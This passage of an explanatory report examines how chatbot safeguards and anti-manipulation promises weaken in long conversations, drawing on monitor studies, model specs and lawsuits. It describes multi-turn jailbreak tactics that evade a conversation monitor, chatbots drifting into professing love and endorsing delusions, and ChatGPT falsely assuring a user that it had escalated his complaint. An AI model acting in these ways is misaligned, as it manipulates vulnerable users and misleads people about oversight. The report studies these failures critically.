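The researchers tested this on artificial eight-turn conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless but on similar topics. Given one of each at random, the formula scored the harmful one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People often change the subject for innocent reasons, so drift alone is a poor warning sign.

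Mishra and colleagues then trained a small neural network to process these signals turn by turn, along with others such as reply length. They used five kinds of attack, including splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and hiding it among long harmless messages.

The network scores each conversation, and the company has to decide how high a score triggers an alarm. When the researchers set this threshold to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, the monitor also flagged all the harmless real chats they tried. They then scored 1,000 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and chose a threshold that no more than 1% of them would exceed. At that threshold, the monitor flagged none of the 1,000 chats and caught all the harmful conversations in the test.

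A slight change in how people chat could bring the false alarms back, because all 1,000 harmless chats must have scored between the first threshold, 0.476, and the second, 0.492. The detection figures are also inconsistent. The reported share of harmful conversations caught rises from 90% at the lower threshold to 100% at the higher one, but raising a threshold can't catch more of them if the scores stay the same. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

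The monitor was also less reliable against unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers trained it without examples of harmful requests split into parts, it usually scored those conversations lower than harmless ones. They also tested a closely related version on 750 attacks that the paper describes as human-written and that came from outside the artificial set. It ranked most of them above harmless chats but, at its original threshold, caught only about 21%. A company would have to keep adjusting the threshold as users and attacks changed.

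A simpler approach, having the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini read each full transcript, did better on the artificial conversations. It separated harmful conversations from harmless ones without a mistake in the three kinds of attack it was tested on. It took one to three seconds and cost about $0.0003 per conversation. But these transcripts were short, and safety classifiers often miss harmful passages in much longer text.

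The monitor was designed for conversations in which users seek forbidden information, so it might not detect someone in distress. It could detect that Dana's chatbot had stopped refusing questions about doses, but it would be less likely to detect that she was sleeping badly, skipping meals and cancelling plans.

Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms, because crises are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation in a given week that explicitly indicates suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 users once a week, detects 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

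| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 150 | About 143 |
| Without such signs | 99,850 | About 999 |

Seven out of eight alarms would be false, or about seven million false alarms a week among 700 million weekly users. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people in danger, a trade-off OpenAI acknowledges.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Anthropic's crisis banner also appears for fiction about suicide, but a novelist can easily ignore it. A false alarm is much more serious if it moves the user to another model, stores a note or cuts off access to a conversation. Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning or a question about what the user intends, and ending the session only if the risk continues.

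### Ending the conversation

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (August 2025) announced that the two models could end conversations in its consumer apps. They may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks. Anthropic developed the feature mainly in case its models have welfare that abusive conversations could harm.

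Anthropic tells its models not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so ending chats doesn't remedy the failure OpenAI described. The restriction makes sense because ending the chat could cut off help. If Dana wrote at turn 150 that she saw no point in going on, ending the chat would remove a possible route to help, though it would also remove a bad influence if the chatbot had been encouraging her.

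The feature is also easy to get around, because a user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Unlike a new chat, an edited one keeps everything before the edit. If the chatbot began to drift at turn 40 and Dana edited her message at turn 140, the chat would still contain 100 turns of drift.

Claude also doesn't always end a conversation when someone wants it to. When a reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature for the article *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, the model "just kept chatting". Claude Opus 4.1 did end the conversation in Sterna and colleagues' test, but the test couldn't show whether a real person in the fictional man's position would have sought help or opened a new chat.

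## What does this do to written promises not to manipulate users?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules against manipulating users, and neither company limits those rules to short conversations. If a model follows them less reliably at turn 200 than at turn 1, a user in a long conversation has less protection than the documents suggest.

### What the two documents promise

OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, keeps its "red-line principles" unchanged from the previous version, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In one of them, OpenAI (2025) says it will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or "for undermining human autonomy". This mainly restricts what people do with the models, such as running a propaganda campaign. If Dana's chatbot pressed her to keep talking at three in the morning, OpenAI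 is the only party that might be using it to manipulate her.

Other parts of the Spec cover how the model itself treats users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that human agency is now one of the Spec's five core values, defined as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the model's default rules. OpenAI also says it is committed to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

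OpenAI made two relevant additions in October 2025, two months after it admitted that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a new section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the chatbot as a companion. OpenAI gave this section the highest level of authority, so users and developers could not switch it off. It also extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge a user's feelings "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas".

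Anthropic comes closer to a plain promise not to manipulate the person in the conversation. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude may appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance.

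### Do they mention long conversations?

In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI treated very long conversations as a memory problem. It warned that ChatGPT may cut part of the history, and that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model.

Another rule in that version applies more directly to drift, though OpenAI doesn't use the word. The model should not let "its own previous messages" influence how it interprets higher-level principles. A model that always followed this rule would not treat one declaration of love as permission for the next. Mowshowitz describes the instruction hierarchy as fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version, so the rule probably remains. Anthropic also asks Claude to resist persistent pressure on its values. Both companies tell their models to keep to their principles, but neither company warns users in these passages that a model may do so less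 reliably later in a conversation.

Newsroom America reports that the 2026 Spec also has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. That could help a model connect Dana's remark about saving pills with her later question about how long they keep. But 150 affectionate turns are also evidence that she likes an affectionate chatbot. OpenAI lets context alone change a model's tone and style, so the rules permit some persona drift. OpenAI writes that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", and they can change only at someone's explicit request.

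### From length to a weaker promise

The case that long conversations undermine these promises has four steps:

1. The rules cover every reply, at turn 200 as much as at turn 1.
2. Most of the evidence that models follow them comes from short conversations.
3. Models can follow rules less reliably as a conversation grows.
4. The people who talk longest may be the easiest to influence.

If all four are right, the promise may be weakest for the people who need it most.

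The first step is mostly right. OpenAI's highest-level rules apply in every conversation, but users can change some defaults. If Dana asks the chatbot to praise everything she writes, its flattery at turn 200 might be within the rules.

For the second step, the best evidence is OpenAI's own broad test of whether its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 parts of the document. The model writes one reply to each conversation, and GPT-5 Thinking scores the reply from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

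A test with so few conversations can't establish much about any single rule. If three of them test the rule on emotional reliance, a model that breaks this rule 60% of the time would still have a 6% chance of passing all three (0.4³). Guo and Wolfe call the test a "zoomed-out, low-resolution view". They used simple, everyday situations in which nobody tries to trick the model, and they list longer conversations among their next steps.

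Both companies have also tested longer conversations, on subjects such as self-harm instructions and sycophancy. But neither appears to have published failure rates for manipulation at both turn 10 and turn 200.

The third step is true of some models and some behaviours. In a test of long conversations about self-harm, OpenAI found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 "holds up better over long conversations", which implies that the earlier version held up worse. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer after a long history full of another chatbot's bad replies, so length doesn't always weaken a promise.

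### Who has very long conversations?

There is little public data on the fourth step. Microsoft reported in 2023 that about 1% of Bing chats had 50 or more messages, but that figure doesn't show who had those long chats.

OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of vulnerability in a given week. About 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about 1.05 million and 490,000 people, with some overlap. OpenAI didn't say whether these people had longer conversations than other users.

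In the donated chat logs of people who experienced delusions, romantic messages were associated with longer conversations, but we can't tell from these logs what share of all long conversations involve vulnerable people. Many probably don't involve them. One of the longest sessions in the drift experiments, at 1,242 turns, was with a coding agent, and a programmer who spends a week fixing software may be no easier to manipulate than anyone else.

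Long conversations with a chatbot may also make users vulnerable. Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness before his three weeks of talking to ChatGPT about mathematics. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* makes a similar point, that flattery changes people who spend a long time with chatbots that keep validating their views. If so, a company can't identify everyone at risk when the conversation begins.

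The fourth step is therefore plausible for long personal conversations, but unproven for long conversations in general. Companies could settle this with data they already have. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations to see how often AI undermines people's own judgement, and found that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Sorting such conversations by length would show whether the problem is concentrated in the longest ones.

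### Is any of this manipulation?

Most of the measured failures are not manipulation in the ordinary sense. To manipulate Dana, a chatbot would have to influence what she believes or does by bypassing her judgement, for example by making her feel guilty for seeing a friend. The table compares that standard with what researchers measured when they gave GPT-5.4 longer histories.

| Behaviour | With a longer history | Is it manipulation? |
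|---|---|---|
| Fails to discourage self-harm | More common | No. The user goes without help, but the chatbot doesn't push them towards anything |
| Endorses a delusion | More common | Sometimes. It may be a mistake, or it may exploit the user's trust |
| Claims to love the user or share a special bond | More common | Often close to it, because it gives the user a false reason to stay |
| Flatters the user | No clear change | Sometimes, depending on what the flattery leads the user to do |

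The tests also lacked some of the evidence needed to detect manipulation. In a replay test, the researchers discard the new reply before any user reads it, so nobody can observe whether it would have changed a user's decision.

ChatGPT came closer to manipulation at the end of Brooks's conversation. Once he realised that it had been encouraging a delusion, he told it that someone needed to report this to OpenAI. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT falsely promised to "escalate this conversation internally" and, when Brooks doubted this, falsely assured him that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag.

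A reply like that could stop someone from reporting the problem another way. But the conversation's length may not have caused it, because a chatbot that is wrong about its own abilities can make the same claim in its first reply. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### Can a chatbot manipulate without meaning to?

One answer is that a chatbot that has drifted doesn't break such a promise, because manipulation requires an aim. A con artist picks his words for what they will make the victim do. The chatbot may write "I'd miss you" only because its context is full of similar sentences, as Bing's was when it kept declaring its love to Roose.

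The other answer is that manipulation depends more on the method than on the motive. People reasonably call a slot machine manipulative, even though it has no motives, because it keeps them playing by exploiting a weakness. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people often like being flattered, so training can favour replies that win users over, even if nobody planned it and the model has no aims.

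Researchers could narrow this disagreement by copying Dana's conversation at turn 150 and continuing it in two ways. In one copy she writes that she is going to bed, and in the other she asks for a soup recipe. If the chatbot becomes much more affectionate when she is about to leave, its affection serves to keep her there, whatever is going on inside the model. If it is equally affectionate in both, it is probably continuing in the same style.

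Companies can also write rules that don't depend on a chatbot's intentions. OpenAI's section on real-world ties concerns language that *could contribute* to isolation or reliance, so a chatbot can break it by declaring its love, even if it has no aim in doing so. It is less clear how Anthropic's rule against optimising for engagement applies to a model that drifts, because "optimising" suggests a goal. For long conversations, rules about behaviour and its likely effects are easier to test than rules about intentions.

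### A target or a guarantee?

OpenAI doesn't present the Spec as a guarantee. In March 2026 it described the Spec as partly a target and wrote that it is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the current version, updated in October, and that it is exploring new training methods.

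OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. The last two reasons fit long conversations well, since a developer can't train a model on every way 200 turns might unfold.

Publishing a target is useful even when models miss it. Without one, outsiders couldn't tell whether a chatbot's declaration of love at turn 150 was a mistake or part of the design. Companies would also have to write weaker rules if they could publish only what their models already do.

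But OpenAI also says that the Spec contains "public commitments", and it phrases its red lines as things it "will not allow". An ordinary reader would struggle to tell the commitments from the aspirations. OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, but that distinction means little to someone using the app.

The "target" defence also weakens with time. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec for behaviour zero to three months ahead. By that standard, its models should have followed the October 2025 rule on real-world ties by about the end of January 2026. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4, which came out in March, still declared love or claimed a special bond in 11.1% of its scored replies with the short history. It did so more often with longer histories. Those conversations were unusually troubled, so the figure doesn't describe normal use, but the rule matters most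 in conversations like these.

Improvements can also reach some users before others. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to reduce "overly flattering language" for ChatGPT users who were on the Free or Go plan or signed out, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI didn't change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. The update may have been less necessary for that model, but OpenAI doesn't say so in its notes.

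### What eight states allege

Courts may soon have to decide how much OpenAI's public statements about safety commit it to. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against the company in their own courts. The same outside lawyers worked on all eight complaints, and large passages of them are identical.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states emphasise claims made to parents and also accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The states' other objections include the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

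In these lawsuits, the states accuse OpenAI itself of manipulation. They treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, keep them engaged and make them dependent. Accusing the company avoids the question of whether a chatbot can have aims, but the states would need evidence of what OpenAI intended.

Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged engagement, including among minors. The state also alleges that ChatGPT urged minors to share personal details and sometimes steered them away from confiding in relatives or friends. Steering them away would conflict with OpenAI's rule on real-world ties, at least if it happened after October 2025.

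OpenAI responded by pointing to its safeguards and saying it continues to strengthen them. The courts have not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

Bernard and Hendrix write that the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They don't mention the August 2025 admission about long conversations, though the complaints themselves may. The states could use that admission to argue that OpenAI knew about the weakness while it promoted ChatGPT as safe. OpenAI could reply that it had told the public, but a blog post is easy to miss. A notice in the app at turn 100 would have been a better warning.

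Calling the Spec a target may not be enough to protect OpenAI in court. Iowa is suing under its Consumer Fraud Act, and in consumer protection cases courts generally consider how customers would understand a claim, not only what the company meant by it. Few customers will have read the Spec, so advertising and statements to parents are more natural grounds for such a case. The Spec can still serve as evidence. In the Raine lawsuit, the family uses earlier versions to argue that ChatGPT worked as OpenAI designed it. But if courts treated every published target as a guarantee, companies would have a reason to publish vaguer targets.

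### A promise that states its limits

Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should explain how they make models follow their specs and report how well the models do so. A company could also put the limits into the promise itself. Here is an invented illustration:

> In text conversations of up to 200 turns with adults who want companionship, our chatbot will say it loves or needs the user, or discourage them from seeing other people, in no more than 1% of conversations. We test each new version in the consumer app with simulated users, and trained reviewers check the results.

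It names a behaviour, a tested length, a maximum failure rate and a test method. The rate applies to whole conversations because a 1% limit on failed *replies* would be far too lenient. If failures were independent, a 200-turn conversation could have an 87% chance of at least one.

To support the claim, the company would need to run several hundred full conversations. If 1% of conversations really failed, 299 in a row without a failure would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). A clean run of 299 is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If some conversations fail, the company needs a larger test:

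| Conversations that failed | Conversations needed to support "no more than 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 3 | 773 |

Even the smallest of these tests involves nearly 60,000 replies, so a model would have to do most of the grading. If it missed one failed conversation in five, the company would need about 373 clean conversations instead of 299. The reviewers would have to check a sample of the conversations the model passed, as well as those it flagged, to find out how many failures it misses.

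The company would also need evidence that its simulated users still behave like real ones at turn 180, because models playing users tend to become less convincing by then. Replay tests that put the same message after short and long histories would show whether the risk rises towards the end of a conversation. The company would have to repeat this work after each update, even if the model's name stayed the same. GPT-5's results on one set of delusion tests changed greatly between August and October 2025.

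Roughly 1.05 million people show heightened attachment in a week. If each did so in one conversation, a promise with a 1% failure limit would still allow about 10,500 of those conversations to fail.

It also wouldn't cover the longest conversations. At Dana's rate of about 393 tokens a turn, Brooks's million words would be roughly 3,300 turns, and he would have passed turn 200 on his second day. But a company that had published this limit could have the app tell him then that his conversation was longer than the company had tested.
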